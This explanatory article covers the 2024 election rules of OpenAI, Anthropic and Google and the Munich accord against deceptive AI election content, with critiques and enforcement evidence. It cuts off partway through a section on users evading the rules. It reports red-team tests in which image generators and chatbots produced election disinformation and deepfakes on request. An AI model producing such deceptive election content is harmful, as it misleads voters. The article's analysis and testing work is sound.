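# AI companies' 2024 election rules and the Munich accord on deceptive AI

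## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google restricted in 2024

In 2024 three leading developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or audio on request) limited its use in elections. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, banned political campaigning with their models, although OpenAI's ban was narrower than some press coverage suggested. Google stopped its chatbot, Gemini, from answering some kinds of election questions but did not ban campaigning. In February the three companies also joined 17 other technology companies in signing the Munich accord, a voluntary agreement against deceptive AI-made election content. People have since disagreed about whether the companies kept to their rules and the accord, and whether they should have turned away campaigns and voters at all.

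Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, counted about 50 countries, with roughly half the world's people, holding elections in 2024. Anthropic, in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), called it the first US election cycle with generative AI tools widely available. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are AI-made audio, video or imagery that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received automated calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. Mozilla listed fake Biden robocalls alongside a fake Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government infectious-disease chief, and attempts to manipulate elections in Argentina and Slovakia. The companies also worried about influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway public opinion while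 hiding who is behind them.

OpenAI and Anthropic also banned some uses that involve no deception. A fundraising email that a candidate's own staff draft with ChatGPT and send under the candidate's name need not deceive anyone, so a rule against it needs some other justification.

### How a usage policy works

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a company's AI models. Companies make these policies binding through their terms of service or model licences, and customers who break them can lose access. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as they stood that spring and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Twenty-six developers explicitly prohibited misinformation or disinformation. Only nine, all startups, prohibited political content such as campaigning or lobbying. The nine included OpenAI and Anthropic,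 but not Amazon, Google or Meta.

A company can apply such a policy in three ways. First, it can train the model to refuse. Typically, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer, so if the raters favour refusing a certain kind of request, the model learns to refuse it. Mozilla mentions a cheaper variant, the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model ahead of the user's words. Second, the company can monitor use. In 2023 OpenAI told Semafor, a news outlet, that it was building a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag requests for large volumes of text that looked like electioneering or lobbying. Third, the company can act against the user's account. Anthropic's practice was to warn the user first and to suspend access only in extreme cases, after a person had reviewed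 the evidence.

A model trained to refuse can respond only to the request it receives, and a request for one campaign email looks much the same whether the sender has twelve recipients or two million. Detecting the volume requires monitoring the account over time. In its earlier rules, OpenAI said that volume was specifically what concerned it.

### OpenAI's rules, and whom they covered

OpenAI (2024) set out its plans for the year's elections in a post on its website on 15 January. The best-known rule barred people from building applications for political campaigning or lobbying "until we know more" about how effective OpenAI's tools might be at "personalized persuasion", meaning messages tailored to the individual reader. OpenAI offered no evidence that AI-written campaign messages did harm, and it worded the rule as something it might lift.

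A second OpenAI rule barred builders from making chatbots that pretend to be real people, such as candidates, or institutions, such as local governments. OpenAI justified this by saying that people want to know whether they are dealing with a real person, business or government. It also barred applications that deter people from voting by misstating voting times, places or eligibility, or by claiming that voting is pointless.

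The rest of the post concerned what OpenAI's own products would do:

- DALL·E, its image generator, would decline requests for pictures of real people, candidates included.
- Images from DALL·E 3 would carry a provenance signal, which is metadata or a watermark that records where a piece of content came from. OpenAI used the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, which encodes the details cryptographically. It was also testing a tool to recognise DALL·E images, with promising early results even on images that someone had since modified in common ways.
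- ChatGPT would send Americans who asked certain procedural questions, such as where to vote, to CanIVote.org, a voting information site. OpenAI arranged this with the National Association of Secretaries of State.

In May, OpenAI began sending European voters to the European Parliament's election site, and it endorsed a US Senate bill to ban deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates in political advertising. From 5 November, ChatGPT referred people who asked for US election results to news agencies or their election board.

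OpenAI's ban on campaigning dates back to at least 15 February 2023, when its *Usage policies* (2023) listed "political campaigning or lobbying" among the uses disallowed for all users. Press accounts tend to date the ban to March 2023, when OpenAI made it more specific. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*, it then covered producing campaign material in high volumes, aiming it at particular demographic groups, and building chatbots for campaigns or advocacy, with an exemption for grassroots advocacy. Kim Malfacini, who helped write the rules, told the *New York Times* that campaigns could use the tools for campaigning, and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". A user of OpenAI's developer forum quoted these remarks in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products* and asked what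 counts as scaled, and whether a firm that writes fundraising emails for dozens of campaigns would break the rules.

OpenAI rewrote the policy again on 10 January 2024, five days before the election post. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the aim was to provide clearer and "more service-specific guidance". Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, noted that three lists of prohibitions had replaced one. The first applied universally, and the second applied to people building on the API, the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. The third applied to people making custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT that can be shared.

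OpenAI's ban on "engaging in political campaigning or lobbying" was in the second and third lists but not in the first, which applied to everyone. That universal list told people to obey the law, harm nobody, respect OpenAI's safeguards, and not use the output to defraud, spam or mislead people. As written, the campaigning ban therefore applied to someone who built a product for writing campaign leaflets, but not to someone who asked ChatGPT to write a leaflet.

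Many people read the ban as covering ordinary users too. The Washington Post ran the headline *OpenAI won’t let politicians use its tech for campaigning, for now* (2024), and Mozilla treated an ordinary ChatGPT subscription as a fair test of the ban. That reading may be wrong, but it is understandable, because "engaging in" campaigning sounds like something any user might do, and the restriction to builders comes from the heading above the line. The narrow reading, that the ban covers only builders, also matches OpenAI's election post, which referred to people who "build applications". It is consistent with OpenAI's later policy changes as well, since the company did not adopt a single set of rules for all its products until October 2025. If the narrow reading is right, the January 2024 rewrite loosened the rules for ordinary users in the same week that newspapers reported a clampdown.

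### Anthropic's wider ban

Anthropic published *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) on 16 February, the day the companies announced the Munich accord. Anthropic already prohibited campaigning and lobbying, and the post explained that this meant candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretend to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns. The reason was much like OpenAI's. Generative AI was new, Anthropic wrote, and it was "taking a cautious approach" to its use in politics. When Anthropic later narrowed the ban, it said it had originally imposed it because of the "unknown risks" of AI-generated content to democratic processes.

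Anthropic was less worried about Claude being used to make deepfakes, because it produced only text. Voting information was a bigger problem, because language models sometimes state false things confidently and Anthropic did not retrain Claude often enough to keep up with particular elections. It therefore planned a pop-up for US users who asked for voting information, offering a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works.

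In May Anthropic rewrote the policy to say more exactly what it meant by campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective 6 June, forbade users to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". It named soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity as examples. Further clauses covered:

- lobbying officials on legislation or policy
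- campaigns that use false information to discredit people or institutions
- disruption of voting or of the count
- false information about candidates or how to vote, and discouraging people from taking part

Anthropic placed all of this under its "Universal Usage Standards", which applied to individuals, developers and businesses. The ban therefore covered everyone who used Claude, however they accessed it, without the uncertainty about scope that OpenAI's three lists create.

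The words "issue or position" make the clause very broad. Taken literally, it forbids a retired teacher from asking Claude for help with a letter to the local paper in favour of a new library. It seems unlikely that Anthropic meant to punish the teacher, and in its October summary of the policy it referred to promoting "a specific candidate, party or issue", without the word "position". But the clause applies at any scale and does not require deception, so users who wanted to stay within the rules could only guess which violations Anthropic would pursue.

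### Google's limits on answers

Google was the first of the three to announce its plans, in December 2023, in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023). It said that "out of an abundance of caution on such an important topic", it would restrict the types of election questions that Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini, and an experimental feature that put AI-written answers into search results would answer from early 2024. Quartz (2024) reported that in March 2024 Google applied the limits to Gemini in India, which had a general election that spring, and in the United States, where the presidential primaries were under way. Google promised similar limits ahead of the European vote in June in *Supporting the Elections for European Parliament in 2024* (2024).

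Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs what users do, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does. Google's limits were of the second kind, unlike the other two measures. Gemini would not answer a restricted question, regardless of who asked it or why. Google did not define the restricted types of question in either the December or the European announcement, so outsiders could find the boundary only by asking questions and seeing which ones Gemini would not answer.

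Weeks before the March rollout, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive ones. Google had announced the election limits two months before the pause, so the problems with the pictures did not prompt them.

Google also required advertisers to disclose realistic AI-made or altered content in election ads, and YouTube was to require a similar disclosure from people who posted videos. Google had SynthID, a watermark embedded in the content, for images and audio from its own models.

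### One campaign and one voter under the three sets of rules

Suppose that in September 2024 a staff member for a US state legislative candidate wanted to use AI to write a fundraising email. OpenAI's campaigning rules did not prevent her from writing it in ChatGPT, though she could not use it to spam or mislead people. If the campaign instead hired a firm whose fundraising product ran on OpenAI's API, the same email would break the policy, because the firm had built an application for campaigning. Anthropic explicitly banned everyone from using Claude to solicit contributions, so the email would break its policy either way. Google had no campaigning ban, but Gemini might still have refused the request if Google's system classified it as an election question, and she would have had to try it to find out.

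The companies also differed on chatbots that speak as a candidate with the candidate's consent. In February 2023, OpenAI allowed products that simulated a living person if that person consented or if the product carried a label such as "parody". Its January 2024 post banned chatbots posing as candidates and did not mention consent. Consent would not have made such a bot acceptable anyway, because OpenAI also banned campaigning applications. The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction* reports that OpenAI soon banned the developer of a bot imitating Phillips, a congressman running for the Democratic presidential nomination. Anthropic had specifically forbidden candidates to build such chatbots. Google's usage policy did not rule them out for their political purpose, though a bot that hid what it was might have violated a more general rule against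 deception.

Suppose an American voter asks ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the date of an election. A chatbot can get this badly wrong. When France called a snap election in the summer of 2024, Claude could not have known the date because its training data ended in April. Anthropic wrote in *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) that it responded by making Claude's cutoff date clearer to users. ChatGPT would probably point the American voter to CanIVote.org, and Claude's pop-up would offer TurboVote. Gemini might not answer at all, though Google had promised that its search engine would show information from state and local election offices at the top of the page for such questions.

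## What the Munich accord promised and what it left out

Twenty companies announced the Munich accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, with commitments that ran only to the end of that year. The accord dealt with deception and did not cover campaigning, which OpenAI and Anthropic banned in their own rules. A company could therefore keep every promise in the accord and still sell its models to political campaigns.

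### Who signed

Microsoft president Brad Smith listed the accord's 20 original signatories in *Meeting the moment* (2024). Eleven developed generative AI: Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. LinkedIn, Snap, TikTok and X ran services on which deepfakes can spread, as did Meta and Google. The others were the chip designer Arm, the security companies McAfee and Trend Micro, and two smaller firms, Nota and Truepic. ElevenLabs sells voice cloning, and researchers believed its technology was used to make the fake Biden robocall, according to Bond's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

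*Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) describes X's signing as one of the biggest surprises, because its owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its content moderation teams. It also notes that Midjourney, which made a popular image generator, had not signed.

The Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists seven names beyond the original 20: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. All but Zefr had joined by mid-May, when the Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024) listed 26 signatories. Zefr, an advertising technology company, publicised the accord in October and was probably the last to join. None of the seven ran a large social network or a popular image generator, so adding them did little to extend the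 accord's reach. Microsoft also owned two of the other signatories, LinkedIn and GitHub.

### What counted as deceptive

The AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) targets Deceptive AI Election Content. It defines this as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either give voters false information about when, where and how they can lawfully vote, or "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials or "other key stakeholders". It does not define "key stakeholders".

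A recording that clones a candidate's voice to announce the wrong voting date would meet the accord's definition in two ways, by faking a candidate and by misinforming voters. But if it went out as an automated phone call, as in New Hampshire, only part of the accord would help. The signatories promised to look for deceptive content on their own online platforms, and no telephone company signed.

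If the same person had a chatbot write the false date into a text message and sent it to 50,000 voters, the definition would not cover the message, because it is text. The definition would still cover an AI-generated picture of an official-looking notice with the same date.

The accord also leaves out crude editing, such as slowing down a real video with ordinary software so that a candidate sounds drunk. The signatories acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" can serve similar purposes, but they limited their promises to AI-made content on the grounds that it was new. If the editor used an AI tool to alter the candidate's voice, the accord's definition would probably cover the result.

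Whether the accord covers satire depends on whether the fake is likely to fool anyone. An obvious parody is not "convincing", and a clear label would usually stop a realistic one from being deceptive. O'Brien and Swenson reported that before Indonesia's election in February 2024, a party leader shared a video with the cloned face and voice of the dead dictator Suharto, and disclosed in the post that AI had made it. Some critics called the video a misuse of AI to sway voters, but it probably did not meet the accord's definition. A realistic satirical video that somebody reposts without its label is a harder case. Platforms promised to "pay attention to context" and to safeguard satirical and political expression, which left each platform to decide how to treat such videos.

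An honest campaign advert written by an AI model could break both Anthropic's and OpenAI's campaigning rules, even though it is clearly not Deceptive AI Election Content under the accord.

The accord and the campaigning bans barely overlapped. Both covered a campaign's use of AI to fake an opponent's voice or face, but most campaign work involves no such fakes. The accord did not require OpenAI's campaigning ban, though Bond mentioned the ban among signatories' existing efforts in areas the accord covered.

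Anthropic's signature is a little puzzling for the same reason. Claude produced only text, so nothing it wrote could be Deceptive AI Election Content. Only the promises about sharing knowledge, informing the public and talking to outside experts applied to Anthropic. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*, where signatories described their own work up to September 2024, Anthropic reported that it had made its campaigning ban clearer and had tested Claude before elections in India, Mexico, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. This work may well have been useful, but it mostly concerned misuse that the accord did not cover.

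### The goals and the eight commitments

The signatories named seven goals:

- prevention, meaning precautions against people generating deceptive content
- provenance signals
- detection
- "responsive protection", meaning quick and proportionate reactions to incidents
- evaluation, meaning joint efforts to learn from what happened
- public awareness
- resilience, meaning defensive tools and education for society at large

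In pursuit of these goals, they committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. Develop and implement technology to reduce the risks. This "could include" classifiers, watermarks or signed metadata. Signatories would also work "toward attaching" machine-readable information to realistic output, "as appropriate".
2. Assess the models in scope for the risks they might present.
3. Seek to detect deceptive content on their own online platforms. This "might include" using detection technology, reading other companies' provenance signals, letting creators disclose their use of AI or taking reports from the public.
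4. Seek "to appropriately address" the content they detect, consistently with free expression and safety.
5. Share best practices, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals in response to incidents.
6. Provide transparency about how they address such content, for instance by publishing their policies.
7. Continue to engage with civil society groups, academics and other experts.
8. Support efforts to foster public awareness and resilience, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

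Some of the accord's promises are firmly worded, including those to assess models, share best practices, provide transparency and keep talking to outsiders. But these promises are also easy to keep. A company can assess a model without telling anyone the result, and it can arguably satisfy the transparency promise by putting a policy on its website, which is the first example the signatories gave.

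The accord's wording is looser where a promise could require more of companies. A platform could be "seeking to" detect deepfakes and still find very few. The fourth commitment applies only to content "we detect", so a platform with poor detection would have little to address. It could make a feeble effort and still argue that it had kept both promises.

The goals contain similar gaps. The prevention goal is "researching, investing in, and/or deploying reasonable precautions", so signatories might meet it through research alone. Another goal is to provide "swift and proportionate responses", but the commitments don't include the word "swift". Joint evaluation is also a goal, but none of the eight steps directly commits signatories to it.

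The accord's scope was narrower than its title suggests. It covered large, publicly accessible platforms and "open foundational models", which developers release for others to download and run. It exempted models and demos intended for research or primarily business-to-business uses. The signatories did not specify whether this exemption applied to a model that a company offers to the public in one product and to businesses in another. The accord may therefore have left out OpenAI's API, even though OpenAI's own ban on campaigning covered it.

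Signatories also agreed to manage the risks "in line with their own policies and practices", so they rarely had to change their rules. The accord had no numerical targets, outside audits, compulsory reports or penalties. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out that the companies did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. Microsoft went further on its own. Smith promised that the company would remove such content from LinkedIn and its gaming network, hear appeals from users and publish an annual transparency report.

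The accord's terms were so open that signatories could count very different things as progress. LG AI Research cited ChatEXAONE, an assistant meant to make LG's employees more productive, because it gives sources for its answers. More relevantly, GitHub, where programmers share code, changed its rules in April 2024 to address tools for making synthetic disinformation and nonconsensual sexual imagery, and then acted against projects that broke the new rules.

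### The case for a loose agreement

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that no company, government or civil society group could deal with the problem alone. AI-generated content, he told Bond, "moves across the internet at great speed from one platform to the next". For example, an image generator can attach a provenance signal to an image, but this does little for voters unless the social network where the image ends up can read the signal and show a label. The generator and the network therefore need a common standard, and a joint agreement is a sensible way to get one.

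Smith argued that time was short. Microsoft staff had spent less than $20 on computing to make realistic videos of him giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, languages in which he speaks only a few words. More than 65 countries were due to hold elections between March and December. Smith did not expect the accord to solve the problem, but told a panel in Munich that it would help "manage this new reality", according to GZERO Media's *Tech accord on AI & elections will help manage the ‘new reality’*. He also thought it would be improper for technology companies to protect elections by themselves, because they were unelected, and he called for new laws.

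The accord's vagueness probably helped it get signatures, and X might well have stayed out if the terms had been stricter. Clegg told O'Brien and Swenson that the accord was not meant to "impose a straitjacket on everybody", since each company had its own content policies.

This is a good argument for cooperation and for letting companies keep different content rules, but it does not explain why the accord did not require them to report. Meta and X could have disagreed about which deepfakes to remove and still published how many they removed.

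### First objections

Free Press, a media policy advocacy group, objected on the day of the signing. In its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* (2024), senior counsel Nora Benavidez argued that technology companies commit to vague democratic standards at every election and then fail to deliver fully. Free Press had counted 17 policies that Meta, Twitter and YouTube dropped between November 2022 and November 2023. The three companies had also laid off more than 40,000 people. That figure covers all kinds of staff, but Free Press reported significant cuts among those who handled moderation and safety. Benavidez wanted companies to rehire staff and have people who know local languages review what the automated tools did.

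*Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024), from the Brussels economic policy think tank Bruegel, called the complaints about vagueness and missing enforcement "valid, but also beside the point". It argued that nobody had a complete solution and that even a perfect one would have come too late for that year's elections. Bruegel expected companies with experienced staff to step up their existing work, and thought the others could at least exchange methods and be open about their practices. This is a fair answer to anyone who wanted binding global rules in February 2024, but it doesn't address Benavidez's point about staff, because companies can hire moderators without waiting for a law.

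Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University's law school, told Governing magazine that the accord did not mention unsecured open-source systems. He added that its commitments could not stop people from using these systems to interfere in elections. He was wrong on the first point, since the signatories explicitly included open foundational models in the accord, but largely right on the second. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer cannot see what they make with it or close their account, and a skilled user can often remove the labelling.

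The signatories had a partial reply, because a deepfake needs an audience and the commitments on detecting and addressing deepfakes apply whatever tool produced them. Smith considered detection essential because he assumed that determined attackers, especially governments, would build their own tools. But these commitments have the loosest wording in the accord. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, another think tank, told Governing that "seeking is one thing, doing is another".

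The Brennan Center (2024) also objected that the accord did not cover AI-generated text, although people had already used chatbots to help spread election misinformation. The signatories did not explain the omission in the accord. One possible reason is that large platforms already had rules against false voting information in any form. Meta, for instance, removed false posts about voting dates and methods whether or not AI had written them. Such rules would not cover text messages or emails, and they placed no duty on chatbot developers.

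The Brennan Center, though, thought the accord's greatest weakness was that outsiders could not tell whether companies were keeping their promises. Half of the companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration the previous summer, but had reported too little since then for outsiders to judge whether they had kept them. The Center asked for monthly reports on matters such as how much AI-generated content each company removed, how often it blocked users from making election material, and how many moderators it employed for each language. It accepted that the accord could make "a real difference" if companies followed through.

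Lisa Gilbert, executive vice president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, welcomed the accord in *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*. But she called on companies to hold back risky technology, especially text-to-video tools, until adequate safeguards existed, which no signatory had offered to do. OpenAI had unveiled a text-to-video tool the day before the signing.

### After the commitments expired

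The commitments lapsed at the end of 2024. The following February, Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* set out what should come next. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, published five proposals for companies:

- Keep safety teams properly staffed between elections as well as during them.
- Publish enforcement numbers and the accuracy of automated decisions, following the Santa Clara Principles, an existing transparency standard for social media.
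- Test products thoroughly, since leading chatbots had given incorrect answers to more than a third of election questions in research.
- Give independent researchers better access to data.
- Continue to share methods and information about threats, and set up formal channels for outside advice.

The proposals on staffing, numbers and data access would have made it easier to judge whether a company was keeping its promises. That same month, the Brennan Center reported that many signatories had not described their progress despite several opportunities. The organisers in Munich held a roundtable on the accord and the future of AI and elections, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, but announced no renewal there.

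On 16 March 2026, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, wrote to 17 companies about the coming midterms. Several of them, including Midjourney, Canva and Reddit, had never signed the accord. Warner (2026) described it and similar voluntary efforts as "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media. He listed measures of his own and invited companies to commit publicly, but he did not ask them to renew the accord.

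Warner's list was firmer than the accord in several places. He asked developers to attach provenance signals, including prominent visible watermarks, to any media people made with their products, whereas the accord had signatories "working toward" this. He wanted developers to impose the same duty on businesses that resell their tools, which would narrow the gap left by the business exemption. He also included makers of media editing software, so his requests covered fakes made without AI. For social networks, he suggested a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. But these were still requests, and like the accord, they did not cover AI-written text.

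Three months later, on 17 June, 24 civil rights and voting groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), they called the accord an important starting place but asked for much that it lacked. They wanted companies to publish reports before and after the November election, with enforcement figures for each policy and language. They also wanted chatbots to send people with voting questions to election offices or trusted nonpartisan sources instead of answering. They urged developers to restrict the use of their tools for campaign material, or at least to require labels on it. The groups were thus asking for both the accord's commitments and the 2024 usage restrictions.

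No company appears to have recommitted publicly. A week before the groups published their letter, Bernard (2026) compared the companies' election plans in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and found that each company was following its own. OpenAI and Google were still attaching provenance signals to AI-generated media, so some of the work had continued after the accord ended. Microsoft, whose president had argued for the accord in 2024, did not appear to have updated its election plans. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior Democrats in Congress were still pressing technology companies for stronger safeguards on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms.

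## Whether the rules were enforced and the promises kept

People who call the 2024 rules weak may mean that nothing forced the companies to keep their promises, that the companies did not enforce the rules against users, or that a determined user could get around them. These complaints are separate, because a company could police its users strictly without any outside pressure, and a user it banned could still switch to another company's model.

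### What held the companies to their promises

Little except the risk of embarrassment pushed the companies to enforce their rules or keep their promises. The Munich accord had no audits or penalties. A usage policy allows a company to close a customer's account but does not normally require it to.

In May 2024 Warner, who then chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, told reporters that it was time for AI companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024). He then wrote to the 26 companies that had signed the accord by that point and gave them ten days to answer nine questions. In the letter, which appears in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024), he asked, among other things, whether companies attached provenance signals to media made with their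 products, how victims of impersonation could report it, and whether social networks would join a common database of content that broke their rules.

Warner wrote that the accord's impact would depend on the "efficacy – and durability" of what the companies did. But he asked for only one figure, the engagement rate for public education campaigns. He did not ask how many deepfakes a company had found or how many it thought it had missed.

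The fullest attempt to check on the signatories is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The Center's staff rated each company on each of the eight commitments for three occasions when companies could report their progress: Warner's letter, the September 2024 updates on the accord's website, and a request the Center sent to all 27 signatories that December. The ratings were "met", "partly met" and "not met", and "not met" included cases where a company provided no information. Staff excused companies from commitments that did not apply to their products, so they did not expect the chip designer Arm to have rules about deepfakes.

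The Center found that 85 percent of companies gave Warner at least some information. Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Center. Companies that responded addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments, or a little over five of the eight, although replies to Warner averaged 75 percent. Six companies reported on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok.

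Some of the replies gave few specifics. Amazon (2025) sent the Center a description of its general work on AI safety and security that never mentions elections, though it covers the watermarks in Amazon's image and video models, which are relevant to the accord. X assured Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but did not say what the teams were doing about such attempts.

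The study's main limitation is that it measures what companies disclosed, not what they did. Brennan Center staff accepted the companies' claims without checking them. The center's appendix on its method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), reports that 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings were given because a company had not submitted a report.

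Google's ratings on public education illustrate the problem. In its update for the accord's website, Google wrote in general terms that it supported media literacy, and the Center rated the commitment "partly met". In its reply to Warner, Google gave specifics, including €25 million for media literacy programmes, and the Center rated the same commitment "met". Google need not have behaved any differently in the two cases, since one document was simply more detailed than the other. The Center used each company's best rating on each commitment for its overall scores, which reduces this problem but only for companies that wrote at least one good report. A company with excellent detection and a silent press office would still score badly. (Silence does count for something here, though, because transparency was one of the promises.)

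Outside researchers could have tested the companies' products, but at some risk. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI's rules barred outsiders from deliberately circumventing its safeguards unless OpenAI supported the work. More than 350 people from industry, academia and the media had signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect researchers who did such testing in good faith. For future accords, the Brennan Center proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits of their conduct.

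### How well the companies policed their users

On 15 January 2024, the day OpenAI published its election plans, Mozilla used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to generate campaign adverts tailored to different kinds of US voter. This took about five minutes and required no special tricks. Mozilla concluded that OpenAI did not appear to enforce its policy, and had probably neither trained nor instructed ChatGPT to refuse such requests. OpenAI had not reacted by the time Mozilla published its results.

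Mozilla's test is good evidence that ChatGPT would do campaign work, but weaker evidence that OpenAI was neglecting a rule. Mozilla quoted the ban from the lists that applied to builders. If it covered only builders, Mozilla's adverts did not break it. This does not entirely excuse OpenAI, because Engadget had reported that ChatGPT was easy to exploit for political messaging under the earlier ban, which covered all users. Mozilla's test also couldn't show whether OpenAI would have noticed someone producing thousands of adverts, and OpenAI had said its concern was volume. OpenAI clarified in 2026 that its campaign restrictions apply to everyone, but mainly to messaging at scale and automated outreach, so a handful of adverts like Mozilla's would probably comply.

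Indonesia's election on 14 February 2024 was a better test of OpenAI's enforcement, because it involved people who built products for campaigns. Duffy (2024) reports in *AI in Context* that nine senior campaign staff told Reuters that OpenAI's technology powered many of the AI tools in the election, including the platform of Prabowo Subianto, the leading presidential candidate. One political consultant told Reuters he had built an app on OpenAI's models to write speeches, slogans and social media posts for particular constituencies, and had sold its services to 700 legislative candidates. Reuters could not confirm that number, according to iTnews Asia's *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia goes to the polls*.

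The consultant denied that his app created political campaigns, and said it supported "the decision-making process of candidates". But an app that writes slogans for candidates seems to fall under a ban on campaigning applications. OpenAI told Reuters that an initial review had found "no evidence" of its tools being used in the election, although it was still investigating. The Indonesian staff may have been exaggerating, but Duffy thought it more likely that OpenAI could see little of what people were doing with its models around the world, and argued that no AI company could yet prevent the uses its policies banned.

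After the US election, companies published some figures on their own enforcement. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the vote, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Kamala Harris, JD Vance, Biden and Tim Walz. Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) reports 590,000 rejected requests for images of the same five people over the same month. Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, account bans.

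Nobody can work out a success rate from these figures, because the companies did not say how many violations got through. If ChatGPT had also produced 2,500 forbidden pictures of the five politicians, it would have stopped 99 percent of the attempts. If it had produced 250,000, it would have stopped only half, and OpenAI could have published the same number. Meta's higher count doesn't show that Meta was stricter, since more people may have asked, or the same people may have kept trying. A refusal is also milder than an enforcement action, because the user keeps the account and can try again.

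Anthropic's figure looks surprisingly small. Its ban covered every user and, read literally, any advocacy on a political issue, so users probably broke it more than about 100 times in a year.

Anthropic wrote that a small proportion of election-related conversations violated its policy, mostly through campaigning. It may have missed most of the violations, or noticed them and decided that the trivial ones did not merit a warning. Anthropic could probably have made it clearer which happened. It used Clio, its tool for sorting conversations into topics, to estimate that about two-thirds of election-related conversations around the US vote asked for explanation or analysis. A similar estimate for campaigning, compared with the 100 actions, would have given a rough rate of enforcement.

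Independent tests do better in this respect, because the testers know how many attempts they made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* describes 160 test runs on four image generators in early 2024: ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator, Stability AI's DreamStudio and Midjourney. The tools produced election disinformation in 41 percent of the runs. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 percent. According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI tools can generate misleading election images, claim researchers* (2024), the tools were most likely to produce disinformation when researchers asked for false evidence of election fraud, such as discarded ballots, and less likely to when they asked for pictures of Biden or Trump.

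OpenAI's count of 250,000 refusals includes only requests for pictures of five politicians, where the safeguards seem to have worked relatively well. A fake photograph of ballots in the rubbish need not show any real person, so it would not appear in the count even if ChatGPT refused to make it.

The 41 percent figure does not measure how often ordinary users got misleading images, because the researchers set out to obtain them. Nobody used the test images to deceive voters. The results also came out less than three weeks after OpenAI, Microsoft and Stability AI signed the accord, so they are better evidence of how the companies' tools behaved around the time of signing than of whether the companies kept their promises.

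More recent tests suggest that the weakness has lasted. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026) reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. In October the Center repeated its spring tests on six image generators, and *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements. These tests covered different tools from those of 2024, so they do not show a trend in the failure rate, but they do count against the idea that companies just needed more time.

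### Users who tried to get round the rules

We Deserve Better, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on an election independently of the candidate), hired the startup Delphi to build Dean.Bot. The bot talked to voters in an imitation of Dean Phillips's voice and carried a notice that it was an AI tool.

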